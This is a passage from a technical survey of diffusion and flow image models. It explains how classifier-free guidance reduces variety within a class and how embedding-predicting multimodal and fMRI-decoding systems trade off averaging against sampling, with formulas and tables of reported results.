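| 8 | 83.35% | 37.62% | 79.82% | 45.25% |
| 128 | 82.81% | 38.02% | 79.39% | 45.73% |

If the errors of large steps were the only problem, recall should have risen. It fell by more than five points, so the field that this network learned really does seem to be narrow. But that field is not the mean velocity of the class, because MeanFlow builds guidance into its training target. With ω for the guidance scale, Geng and colleagues train the network on

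$$v_{\text{guided}}(z,t\mid c)=\omega\,v(z,t\mid c)+(1-\omega)\,v(z,t).$$

For the model in this test, which has an FID of 6.17, they list an effective guidance scale of 2 over the whole path. The follow-up by Geng and colleagues confirms this and gives an FID of 32.69 for the same network trained without guidance. The smaller model in the control experiments was almost certainly guided too, because its FID of 18.70 is close to the 18.63 that the MeanFlow paper reports for a scale of 2 and far from the 61.06 without guidance.

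Guidance typically raises precision and lowers recall, as it did for DiT-XL-2, so a sampler that follows a guided field more accurately should show the same pattern whether or not averaging causes any bias. Some of the one-step recall may also be spurious, because about 30% of the one-step images lie outside the real data by the precision measure, and scattered outputs can inflate recall until a second step corrects them.

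Guidance would also explain why the groups still help at 128 steps. SubFlow draws the group first and keeps it fixed in both predictions that guidance compares, so guidance can't change how often each group appears. A finch model with the head-color groups "black" and "red" would draw "red" 30% of the time at any guidance strength.

This makes guidance the more likely cause of the falling recall, but the experiments don't settle it. Repeating the table's measurements on a MeanFlow model trained without guidance would distinguish the two explanations. Recall should stay low at any number of sampling steps if averaging biases the field, but most of the fall should disappear if guidance is responsible.

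## How guidance narrows the outputs of a class

A sampler that follows the exact field of a diffusion model produces every mode in the right proportion. People who sample from text-to-image models normally use classifier-free guidance instead, which deliberately changes the field.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. One network learns to denoise both with and without the condition, because training blanks out the class label in a random 10% or 20% of the examples. At each sampling step the network makes two predictions, D(y,s|c) for the requested class and D(y,s) for images in general. The sampler then uses

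$$D_\omega(y,s\mid c)=D(y,s)+\omega\,\big[D(y,s\mid c)-D(y,s)\big].$$

A guidance strength ω of 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. Larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the class from other images.

### Why people use it

GAN users could already trade variety for quality by drawing less extreme noise, but similar methods produced blurry images in diffusion models. An earlier form of guidance steered the sampler with a separate classifier, which had to learn to classify noisy images. Classifier-free guidance needs only a one-line change to the training code, though it runs the network twice per sampling step.

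Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. The Inception score in the last column is higher when a classifier labels the pictures with confidence.

| Guidance strength | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. With more guidance, the pictures became easier to classify, but the set as a whole matched the data less closely. Pictures of the same class looked more alike, and strong guidance saturated their colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the lost variety could be harmful where the data already underrepresent something. Unlike the first two scores, Stein and colleagues' per-class Vendi scores directly measure variety within a class, and strong guidance lowered them sharply.

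In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) suggest two ways guidance could improve pictures. It could change the ideal distribution in a way that people like, for instance by favouring uncluttered photographs, or it could keep the sampler away from regions where the network has learned the field badly. Their example of the second is a class with one large cluster and eleven small ones. A small network learned the field well only around the large cluster, so unguided samples were inaccurate elsewhere. Guidance of strength 3 moved the samples to the large cluster, which made the errors matter less but lost the small clusters.

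### Not the sharpened distribution

A common explanation says that guidance samples from a sharpened version of the class,

$$p_\omega(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^{\omega}\,p(x)^{1-\omega}.$$

Bradley and Nakkiran show that guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution. At each noise level, the guided field points towards a product of the conditional and unconditional distributions, each raised to a power, but both distributions already contain noise. Sampling from the sharpened distribution would require sharpening the clean data distribution first and then adding noise, which gives a different result.

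They prove the point with bell curves centred on 0, with variance 1 for the class and 2 for all data. With guidance, deterministic samplers and samplers that add fresh noise no longer agree, and neither matches the sharpened distribution:

| Variance of the outputs | ω = 1 | ω = 3 | ω = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened distribution, 2/(ω + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sampler with fresh noise, (2 − 2^(2−2ω))/(2ω − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
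| Deterministic sampler, 2^(1−ω) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

For the sampler with fresh noise, they also found out what guidance does instead. A step of this sampler moves twice as far along the score as a deterministic step. Write S_c for the score of the class and S for the score of all data. Taking one ordinary, unguided step out of the guided one leaves

$$2\big[\omega S_c+(1-\omega)S\big]-S_c=(2\omega-1)\,S_c+\big(1-(2\omega-1)\big)\,S .$$

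The remainder, together with the fresh noise, is a step of *Langevin dynamics*, a procedure that, repeated long enough, would settle into the noisy sharpened distribution with exponent 2ω − 1. Guidance of strength 3 therefore alternates between ordinary denoising and a Langevin step towards the distribution with exponent 5. Each noise level gets only one Langevin step, so the samples never settle into that distribution. The result holds for infinitely small steps, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave the more widely used deterministic sampler as an open question.

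### Three stages of guided sampling

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study the deterministic sampler for classes with several modes. They assume that images in general follow a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a class is a mixture of narrower bell curves, all with the same standard deviation σ. The finch class fits this description, with clusters at +1 and −1 and σ = 0.1.

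The first stage takes place at high noise, where the network can't tell one picture from another. Its prediction for the class is then the class mean, 0.4, and its prediction for all images is the overall mean, 0. With strength 3, the sampler aims at

$$0+3\,(0.4-0)=1.2,$$

which lies beyond the class mean and beyond both clusters. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every ω above 1, there is an initial stretch of sampling in which guided samples are closer to ω times the class mean than unguided ones from the same noise, in average squared distance. (Their printed proof weights the class prediction by 1 + ω, which would put the target at 1.6. The inequality also holds with the usual weighting.)

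This target is temporary. The black-headed birds end near 1.02 because the pull of their own cluster takes over as the noise falls. But the early push permanently lowers the share of red-headed birds. Following the guided paths numerically for the finch gives 11% red heads instead of 30%, while the sharpened distribution would have 7%.

In the second stage the clusters separate. Jin and colleagues prove that, when two clusters are equally far from the overall mean, the rarer one keeps a region from which samples never cross to the other side. This region is the same for every guidance strength. For example, at noise level 0.5 every noisy finch below −0.14 gets a red head however strong the guidance is. Almost 30% of the noisy birds are in that region if the sampler has used no guidance up to that point. If guidance has been on from the start, it has already moved most of them out of the region.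 A companion result covers the birds that were moved: any sample close enough to a scaled-up class mean stays with the more common cluster. The region that counts as close enough grows as the scaling increases.

In the third stage guidance squeezes each cluster. The theorem takes two samples near the same cluster centre and shows that they end closer together with guidance than without it, if the clusters are well separated. In this model the ratio of their final distance to their distance at noise level s is

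$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{\omega/2}\big(1+s^2\big)^{(\omega-1)/2}.$$

Two black-headed finches that are 0.1 apart at noise level 0.2 end 0.045 apart without guidance and 0.009 apart at guidance strength 3. Guidance therefore causes mode dropping early in sampling and concentration late. It produces hardly any blends in this model, although it starts by pulling everything towards a multiple of the mean.

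Jin and colleagues looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", a constant guidance strength of 9 and a high strength used only early both gave mostly similar rooms with large windows and cool colours. Using strength 3 early and 9 afterwards gave more varied layouts and colours. For a parked bicycle, strong early guidance produced side views of nearly every bicycle. These pictures cover only a few chosen prompts, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

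A test of the late stage started from identical noise and added small disturbances after a fifth of the steps. With guidance strength 3 throughout, the pictures of a futuristic city had a mean squared difference of 0.0103. With a schedule that rose to 5 for the last 40% of the steps, the difference was 0.0025, and the flying cars were almost identical. That schedule also lowered the strength to 1 in the middle, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the late increase.

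### Why many dimensions could make guidance harmless

The opposite conclusion comes from Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*. They argue that guidance reproduces the correct distribution when the data have enough dimensions. Their model has two equally common classes, each a single bell curve, centred at m and −m. The difference from Jin and colleagues' model is that the prediction for all images is exact, so it knows about both classes. For the class at m, guidance then adds a multiple of

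$$D(y,s\mid c)-D(y,s)=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\;m\,\Big[1-\tanh\Big(\frac{y\cdot m}{s^2+\sigma^2}\Big)\Big].$$

If the noisy picture clearly belongs to the requested class, the tanh is almost 1 and the whole term vanishes. Guidance pushes the sample into the class before speciation, the point at which samples commit to a class, and does nothing afterwards. Because y·m grows with the dimension d, guidance switches off almost completely when d is large. The effect of the early push also fades quickly. Guidance never acts in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes.

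With a finite number of dimensions d, some error remains, of relative size of order 1/√d. In simulations with d = 2, strong guidance moved the mean outwards and reduced the variance. With d = 200, both effects had practically disappeared, even at a guidance strength of 16.

Cai, Su and Wang (2026), in *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, support parts of both accounts. They assume that the class is a subset of the data and that the prediction for all images is exact, but they allow clusters of almost any shape. Guided paths first move towards an extrapolated mean, as Jin and colleagues found. Near an isolated cluster belonging to the class, the predictions for the class and for all images become nearly equal. If t runs from 0 to 1 during sampling, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of exp(−C/(1 − t)²)/(1 − t), for some constant C. Guidance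 therefore has almost no effect there, and the late squeeze in Jin and colleagues' model doesn't occur.

The high-dimensional result is hard to reconcile with the narrowing measured in real models. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so 1/√d is 0.018, yet Stein and colleagues measured a 60% drop in the effective number of pictures per class under strong guidance. Real classes may be much less separate than this theory assumes. The prediction for all images may also be wrong. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found that the gap between the two predictions grows and then shrinks in four image models, as their theory requires. But they rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when the gap peaks but not how small it gets.

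### A closed-form solution

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from the suspicion that the unconditional prediction is poor. Unconditional samples usually look much worse than conditional ones, so they model images in general as one bell curve and the class as a mixture, as Jin and colleagues do. They add two restrictions. Every cluster centre must lie equally far from the overall mean M, and every cluster must have the same covariance Σ as the overall bell curve. In return they get an exact formula for the guided distribution:

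$$p_\omega(x\mid c)=W(x)\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathcal N\big(x;\,M+\omega(\mu_k-M),\,\omega\Sigma\big),\qquad W(x)\propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\omega-1}{2\omega}\,\lVert z(x)\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here π_k and μ_k are the weight and centre of cluster k, and z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, in units of the cluster spread.

The sum magnifies features by placing every cluster ω times as far from the overall mean and multiplying its variance by ω. The guided field would produce exactly this sum if sampling started from noise with ω times the usual variance. Samplers start from ordinary noise, which is more often close to zero, and W corrects for this by giving more weight to outputs that come from small starting noise. W is largest for the output that comes from zero noise.

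If the overall mean is 0 and the guidance strength is 3, the finch clusters would move to about +3 and −3, so the birds would be three times as black or red as real ones. Zero noise leads to a black head, and the share of red heads drops to 18%.

Pfrommer and colleagues call the collapse bounded, because W can never be narrower than roughly one cluster. A rare mode can still almost disappear, because the clusters move apart as guidance gets stronger, and a weighting of fixed width can then remove almost all of one. In one dimension, the formula gives the finches a red share of Φ(−0.52√ω), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share is 3% at ω = 12 and falls towards zero as ω increases. If both colours were equally common, zero noise would lie exactly on the border between them, and each would keep its half.

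The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer FLUX.2 klein and two ImageNet models. Stronger guidance moved each cluster outwards along its own direction and had no net effect along random directions. Pfrommer and colleagues then tried to predict which mode would dominate. They chose prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, and generated a reference picture from noise with its coarse structure removed. Starting from exactly zero noise often gave damaged pictures. For the prompts in their main test, the share of samples that matched the reference grew with guidance, though other outcomes still appeared at strength 12. They plotted the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is smaller.

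### Where the theories part ways

All three theories treat the class prediction as exact. They differ mainly in the prediction for images in general, as the finch example shows at strength 3. The last row extends the high-dimensional argument to a class with two colours. It assumes that noisy pictures become recognisable as finches at noise level 10 and that guidance has no effect below that level.

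| Prediction for images in general | Red heads | Centre of the black heads | Spread of the black heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bell curve of spread 1 (Jin and colleagues) | 11% | 1.02 | below 0.01 |
| Bell curve of spread 0.1 (Pfrommer and colleagues) | 18% | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| Exact (Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues) | 27% | 1 | 0.1 |

The late narrowing appears only when the unconditional prediction is more spread out than the clusters. Exaggerated features appear when the unconditional prediction is as narrow as the clusters but in the wrong place. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that equal spreads are unrealistic, since images in general should vary more than those in a single cluster of a class. Real networks probably fall between the rows of the table. If so, better unconditional models should make guidance less damaging, and possibly less useful.

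Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues cite a finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that turning guidance off below a noise level of about 0.85 leaves FID unchanged. This seems to favour the theories in which guidance eventually has no effect, but late guidance could still have been removing fine variation, because FID hardly changes when clusters shrink around their centres.

### Guidance at middle noise levels

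The early push does its damage before the colours separate, which suggests starting guidance later. The finch calculation with the bell curve of spread 1 shows how much this helps:

| Noise level at which guidance of strength 3 begins | Red heads |
|---|---|
| From the start | 11% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| Never | 30% |

Stopping guidance early preserves more of the variation in shade within a colour. In the same model, the black heads keep 23% of their normal spread when guidance acts only between noise levels 0.5 and 0.2, but only 5% when it continues to the end.

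Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed such a limited interval and chose its two ends by search. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues later compared it with a guidance strength that varies over time and with their own *power-law guidance*, which multiplies the guidance term by a negative power of the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions. DiT-XL-2 and EDM2-S generate images from ImageNet classes, and MMDiT generates them from captions. Each cell gives FID, then recall.

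| Guidance | DiT-XL-2 | EDM2-S | MMDiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.24, 0.575 | 2.23, 0.582 | 8.6, 0.562 |
| Limited interval | 1.97, 0.602 | 1.69, 0.598 | 8.58, 0.553 |
| Time-varying strength | 2.14, 0.599 | 1.95, 0.591 | 8.3, 0.559 |
| Power law | 2.09, 0.596 | 1.86, 0.600 | 8.3, 0.565 |
| Power law in an interval | 2.00, 0.614 | 1.67, 0.612 | 8.57, 0.552 |

On ImageNet, every alternative improved both numbers. With captions, the gains were small, and limiting the interval lowered recall slightly. The power law results fit the three-stage theory poorly. The power law strengthens guidance at the start, when the gap is small, which should reduce variety according to the theory, yet recall rose on all three models. This doesn't settle the matter, because the methods may have differed in overall strength.

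Jin and colleagues used their analysis to design a schedule in which guidance strength rises linearly to a peak halfway through sampling and then falls, with the average held at the chosen ω. They tested it on 5,000 captions against constant guidance, guidance limited to an interval, and an earlier bell-shaped schedule called β-CFG. They measured variety as the mean squared distance between the LPIPS features of 16 pictures generated for the same caption.

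| Guidance with average strength 9 | FID, 10 steps | Variety, 10 steps | FID, 20 steps | Variety, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39.0 | 1.081 | 29.1 | 1.201 |
| Limited interval | 28.4 | 1.160 | 25.4 | 1.202 |
| Rising and falling | 30.3 | 1.223 | 28.5 | 1.231 |
| β-CFG | 32.2 | 1.242 | 28.3 | 1.239 |

The advantage is large with 10 steps and modest with 20, where the limited interval adds almost no variety. At an average strength of 7, moving the peak from 40% to 80% of the way through sampling reduced variety from 1.231 to 1.162 but improved FID from 28.8 to 27.1.

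In the same experiment, measured variety under constant guidance with 10 steps was 1.066 at strength 3 and 1.081 at strength 9, although the theory predicts a fall. Colour saturation doubled over that range, and pictures with harsher colours may lie further apart in feature space even if their content is more alike. The results support the schedules at a given strength, but they are poor evidence that stronger guidance reduces variety.

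### Guiding with a weaker model

*Autoguidance* keeps the formula but replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a smaller or less trained version of the same conditional model. According to Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, Karras and colleagues found that this improves image quality without reducing variation.

The finch example shows why guiding with a weaker model should preserve more of the rarer mode. Suppose the weaker model has learned only the mean and variance of the class, a broad bell curve around 0.4. In pure noise both models predict 0.4, so their difference is zero and the sampler aims at 0.4 instead of 1.2. At strength 3, following the paths numerically gives 28% red heads, compared with 11% for ordinary guidance. The range of shades within each colour would still shrink, because the weaker model's bell curve is much broader than either colour cluster. A weaker model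 that had learned both colours almost as sharply as the stronger one would narrow them less.

The weaker model also has to draw black and red heads in the right proportions. If it drew them equally often, its class mean would be 0, and the early target would be 1.2 again.

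## Multimodal models that predict image embeddings

A *multimodal* model handles both text and pictures. Many such models generate images with two networks. A language model predicts an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes a picture, from the prompt, and a decoder turns the embedding into pixels. The decoder is often a diffusion model, so the pictures are usually sharp. How much they vary for a given prompt depends mainly on how the language model learned to predict the embedding.

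### Averaging in embedding space

Write f(x) for the embedding of a picture x. During training, the language model sees a prompt c and has to predict the embedding of a real picture that goes with it. Under squared error, its best prediction is

$$\bar e(c)=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\mid c\big],$$

which is a class mean of embeddings instead of pixels. The decoder has learned to draw sharp pictures from embeddings, and it may well draw a sharp picture from this one too.

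Suppose one number in the embedding records a finch's head colour, with +1 for black and −1 for red, while the others record its species and pose. The language model predicts 0.4 for the colour. One decoder might draw a crisp bird with a dark reddish-brown head, which is mode averaging without blur. Another might treat 0.4 as an inexact value for black and always draw a black head, which is mode dropping. A decoder could restore some variety if its training had added noise to the embeddings. With noise of standard deviation 1 on the colour number, an ideal decoder given 0.4 would draw a red head 16% of the time.

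Blur is therefore no longer a reliable sign of averaging. A better test is to run the same prompt many times and see whether the content changes.

*Emu* (2023) describes an early system of this type, in which the language model generates a series of embeddings for the decoder. *Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners* (2023) introduces its successor, Emu2, which combines a language model of 33 billion parameters with a decoder based on SDXL. Emu2 represents each picture as an 8 × 8 grid of vectors from a version of CLIP, a network trained to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. It learns to predict these vectors by minimizing squared error, as do the later systems Seed-X and MetaMorph.

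Predicting the vectors one after another doesn't prevent averaging, because a regressor outputs a mean at every step, whereas PixelCNN samples a value. If two vectors describe two patches of the finch's head, the regressor predicts 0.4 for the first patch, a value that no training picture had, and then has to predict the second patch from it.

### The BLIP3-o comparison

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, compared squared error with flow matching, which builds the embedding from random noise in many small steps. They used the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and about 25 million pictures throughout. The language model reads the prompt followed by a set of trainable *query* vectors, and its outputs at the query positions, Q, carry the information about the picture. With squared error, the loss is

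$$\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}}=\lVert X-WQ\rVert^2,$$

where X is the real picture's embedding and W is a trainable matrix that gives Q the right size. With flow matching, Q becomes the condition for an additional network, a diffusion transformer, which generates the embedding.

They also tried embeddings from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which keep more of a picture's fine detail. The CLIP embedding always has 64 vectors, while the VAE embedding grows with the size of the picture. They used FID on MJHQ-30k to measure visual quality, and GenEval and DPG-Bench to measure how well the pictures followed the prompts.

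| Embedding | Loss | Language model during image training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Squared error | Trained | Nearly the same picture on every run |
| CLIP | Flow matching | Frozen | Best GenEval and DPG-Bench scores |
| VAE | Flow matching | Frozen | Best FID |

Chen and colleagues plot the scores during training and discuss the ranking, but don't list final values. They consider CLIP with flow matching the best design overall, despite its worse FID. FID on this collection penalises differences in style, and they measured a poor score of about 30 for GPT-4o, a strong commercial image generator.

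They attribute the near-identical pictures to squared error. They also describe the decoder as deterministic, although it starts from random noise and could in principle vary whatever the embedding doesn't specify. Measurements in *UniLIP* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the embedding leaves quite a lot unspecified. When Emu2's decoder reconstructed real pictures from their embeddings, the PSNR was only 13.5, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 21% of the full brightness range. A decoder of this kind can therefore vary small details while repeating the content that the embedding specifies.

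The comparison is stronger evidence about variety than about quality. With squared error, the language model gives one embedding per prompt by construction, so a lack of variety is expected. The better scores with flow matching could come partly from the additional network, since Chen and colleagues found that enlarging it helped considerably. The designs also differ in whether the language model was frozen. Chen and colleagues don't measure variety numerically, and the prompt-following scores can't replace such a measure, because a model could score perfectly by drawing the same correct picture every time.

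The final BLIP3-o models use CLIP embeddings, flow matching and larger language models. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version used about 55 million pictures in its main training. It scored 0.84 on GenEval and 81.6 on DPG-Bench, compared with 0.80 and 84.2 for Janus Pro, which generates pictures from discrete tokens. Despite the lower DPG-Bench score, people preferred BLIP3-o's pictures to Janus Pro's for both appearance and fit with the prompt, in a test on about 1,000 DPG-Bench prompts. Seed-X, which regresses embeddings, scored 0.51 on GenEval, but it differs from BLIP3-o in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the loss.

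Several later models also generate embeddings step by step. UniLIP uses a diffusion transformer to generate the features of a CLIP model that Tang and colleagues retrained to preserve pixel detail. The retraining raised reconstruction PSNR to 24.6, and the generator scored 0.90 on GenEval. *UniSpace* (2026) applies flow matching to a representation that combines 768 numbers for meaning with 128 for visual detail. Giving the detail part 75% of the training weight produced an FID of 7.10, compared with 8.99 at 25%. Flow matching can thus produce varied embeddings, but the model still has to learn the details that the decoder needs.

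### Drawing continuous tokens one at a time

Flow matching in BLIP3-o generates all 64 vectors together. *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sequential approach of language models but changes how the model produces each vector, or *continuous token*. A language model can draw each word from a list of probabilities, but continuous tokens have no such list. Earlier image models therefore rounded each token to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which loses detail.

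Li and colleagues instead attach a small denoising network to the sequence model. At each position, the sequence model outputs a vector z that summarises what it knows about the next token x. Training adds noise ε to x, producing x_t at noise level t, and the small network learns to predict the noise:

$$\mathcal L(z,x)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon,t}\big[\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid t,z)\rVert^2\big].$$

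This is the *per-token diffusion loss*. As in any diffusion model, training on squared error at each noise level doesn't turn the finished outputs into averages. Generating a token takes about 100 denoising steps. The sequence model then takes the finished token as input before producing the next z.

The small network adds about 5% to the model's parameters and takes about 10% of the running time. The next table gives FID on ImageNet without guidance. In the models in the last two rows, all known tokens attend to one another, while in the others each token attends only to earlier ones.

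| Generation order | Rounded tokens | Continuous tokens with diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 19.58 | 19.23 |
| Random order | 16.22 | 13.07 |
| Random order, full exchange | 8.75 | 3.43 |
| Random order, full exchange, several at once | 8.79 | 3.50 |

With plain squared error on continuous tokens, the FID was above 100. Squared error leaves no randomness in row-by-row generation. The random-order model that Li and colleagues tested was random only in the order in which it filled the positions.

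Much of the gain over rounded tokens comes from the tokens themselves. When both losses used the encoder designed for rounding, with the diffusion loss taking its values before rounding, switching to the diffusion loss improved FID only from 8.79 to 7.82. Drawing several tokens at once barely reduced quality, even though independently drawn tokens may not fit together. The model still used 64 steps, so each step had plenty of information from earlier ones.

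A model can also draw a continuous token from Bishop's mixture of bell curves. Li and colleagues report that GIVT, which does this, reaches an unguided FID of 5.67 with 304 million parameters, while their own smallest model reaches 3.48 with 208 million. Recall is almost the same, at 0.59 for GIVT and 0.58 for theirs, so the lower FID doesn't indicate that the diffusion loss covers more of the data.

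UniFluid, the model in *Unified Autoregressive Visual Generation and Understanding with Continuous Tokens* (2025), adds a per-token diffusion network to the language model Gemma. It generates text from ordinary word probabilities and samples 256 continuous tokens for each image. The two-billion-parameter version reached an FID of 7.20 on everyday photographs and scored 0.59 on GenEval.

UniFluid uses VAE tokens. *RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried tokens from networks trained to recognise the content of pictures, and initially got much worse results. FID was 3.2 with VAE tokens, 15.1 with DINOv2, 34.1 with SigLIP2 and 67.6 with MAE. These tokens contain 768 numbers each instead of 16, which makes their distribution harder for a small network to learn. Errors also accumulate, because the model predicts from real earlier tokens during training but from its own during generation.

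To address this, they gave every token the same mean and variance and added noise to the tokens during training so that the model learned to tolerate errors. Together, these changes brought the results close to those with VAE tokens. Rescaling alone made training faster but did not reliably improve the pictures. BLIP3-o had less trouble with content-based embeddings, perhaps because its much larger diffusion transformer generates all the vectors jointly.

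### Pictures reconstructed from brain recordings

Researchers also predict embeddings when they try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from *fMRI*, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A recording doesn't determine many details of the picture, so this is another one-to-many problem.

*Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced MindEye, which translates brain recordings into CLIP embeddings for an existing image generator. MindEye draws each embedding from a *diffusion prior*, a diffusion model that generates embeddings, instead of predicting it directly. The idea came from DALL-E 2, which used such a prior to turn text embeddings into image embeddings.

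MindEye also has to find the seen picture among other candidates, so it uses a *contrastive* loss, which makes matching recordings and pictures more similar than mismatched ones. Scotti and colleagues trained versions with and without the prior on one volunteer's recordings. Identification is the share of comparisons in which the seen picture resembles its own reconstruction more than another picture's reconstruction. Guessing would give 50%. Retrieval is the share of cases in which the system finds the seen picture among 300.

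| Source of the embedding | Identification, CLIP features | Identification, Inception features | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, with the contrastive loss on the same output | 82.6% | 81.5% | 13.3% |
| Regression, with the contrastive loss on a separate output | 77.3% | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| Diffusion prior, no separate output | 95.1% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion prior and separate output (MindEye) | 95.0% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

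Averaging is one explanation for the difference, but Scotti and colleagues emphasise the effects of contrastive training, which matches the direction of an embedding and ignores its length. It also tends to leave different kinds of input in separate regions of the embedding space, an effect called the *modality gap*. The image generator is designed to take embeddings from the image region, and the prior moves the predicted embeddings there.

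The modality gap doesn't fully explain the results. When the contrastive loss had its own output, squared-error training alone produced the embeddings for the generator, yet identification was lowest. If the regression was well trained, its poor pictures suggest that the generator handled averaged embeddings badly. However, the prior also adds another network, and the full system draws 16 embeddings per recording and keeps the best picture. If the ablation did the same, the versions with regression had less variety to choose from.

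A prior isn't enough by itself. In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) found that adding a contrastive loss to the prior's training raised identification with CLIP features from 79.5% to 89.4%. More recently, *Neurons++* (2026) trains a diffusion prior, while *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) still predicts full embeddings with squared error.

### Whether an averaged embedding gives a plausible picture

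The average of valid embeddings may not be a valid embedding. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and two random pictures for the same prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.7. The squared length of their mean embedding is 0.7, so its length is about 0.84, and no real picture has an embedding of that length. Rescaling the mean to length 1 would correct the length, but its direction might still not match any picture's embedding.

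The evidence is mixed on what the decoder does with such an embedding. Averaging can produce very poor images with VAE tokens, as Li and colleagues' FID above 100 shows. These tokens store much of a picture's fine detail, and their decoder has little ability to invent plausible detail to replace what is lost. A diffusion decoder given CLIP embeddings can fill in far more.

*Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov et al., 2023) compares several ways of turning a caption's embedding into an image embedding. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption.

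| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption embedding used directly | 25.92 | 0.256 |
| One linear layer | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Diffusion prior | 9.86 | 0.287 |

The linear layer gives one fixed embedding per caption, yet it had the best FID. This is good evidence that a deterministic embedding can lead to realistic pictures. But Kandinsky's decoder also receives the caption, so it can correct or ignore an unclear embedding. The diffusion prior matched captions better and did best with human judges. The FID figures are computed over 30,000 pictures for many captions, so they are a poor measure of variety for any one caption.

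A linear layer trained on only 500 pictures of cats also worked for an astronaut riding a horse, so most of what it learned must apply to pictures in general. It may have learned mainly the shift across the modality gap, which would explain why using the caption embedding directly worked so badly.

*ECLIPSE* (Patel, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained a small embedding predictor with squared error and a contrastive loss. With the decoder of a later Kandinsky version, the 34-million-parameter predictor had a better FID than the original diffusion prior of about a billion parameters (19.16 compared with 20.48). It was also better at giving objects the right colours, shapes and textures. With another decoder, Karlo, its FID was worse than the original's (23.7 to 27.0 compared with 20.6). The predictor takes random noise as input, but neither loss rewards it for using the noise, so the quality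 of its images is not evidence that they are varied.

Distorted pictures don't prove that a model has averaged. MindEye2 samples its embeddings from a diffusion prior, yet its pictures often looked distorted. The decoder reproduced pictures almost exactly from their true embeddings, so the distortion came from the predicted embeddings. Each embedding contains 256 × 1,664 numbers, about 426,000, so a prediction can go wrong in many ways. A second image model repaired the distortions, and people preferred its versions 72% of the time, although identification with CLIP features fell from 94.5% to 93.0%.

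None of these experiments isolates how averaging embeddings affects the decoder's output. A direct test would average the embeddings of many real pictures that fit one prompt, decode the average without giving the decoder the prompt, and compare the resulting picture with those decoded from the individual embeddings.

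## Finer conditions and sampling methods that keep variety

When a condition doesn't fully determine the output, a model has to average over the possible outputs or choose among them. One family of remedies adds the missing information to the condition, and it works with any conditional model. Another changes how a trained diffusion or flow model samples, without retraining it.

### What a finer condition removes

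Let u be an extra piece of information about the output, such as the finch's head colour. The split of the finch's variance into parts within and between the two colours is an example of the *law of total variance*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x\mid c)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid c,u)\mid c\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[x\mid c,u]\mid c\big).$$

The first part is the average variance that remains when the model is given u, and the second is the variance that u explains. The second part can't be negative, so extra information never raises the average remaining variance. For the finch, head colour lowers it from 0.85 to 0.01, and a network trained on squared error then outputs +1 or −1 instead of 0.4.

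The law holds only on average, so a finer condition can still raise the variance in some cases. Suppose half the photographs come from a region where 90% of the birds have black heads, and half from a region where 50% do. Knowing the region lowers the average variance in head colour from 0.84 to 0.68, but in the second region the variance rises to 1.00. The best single answers for the two regions are 0.8 and 0, and both are still blends.

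A finer condition also has a cost at generation time. A user who asks for "a Gouldian finch" hasn't supplied u, so someone or something has to choose it:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_u p(u\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,u).$$

SubFlow draws a group u in proportion to p(u|c), which gives the full distribution. Always taking the most probable u gives only black heads, so mode dropping replaces mode averaging.

### Finding hidden branches

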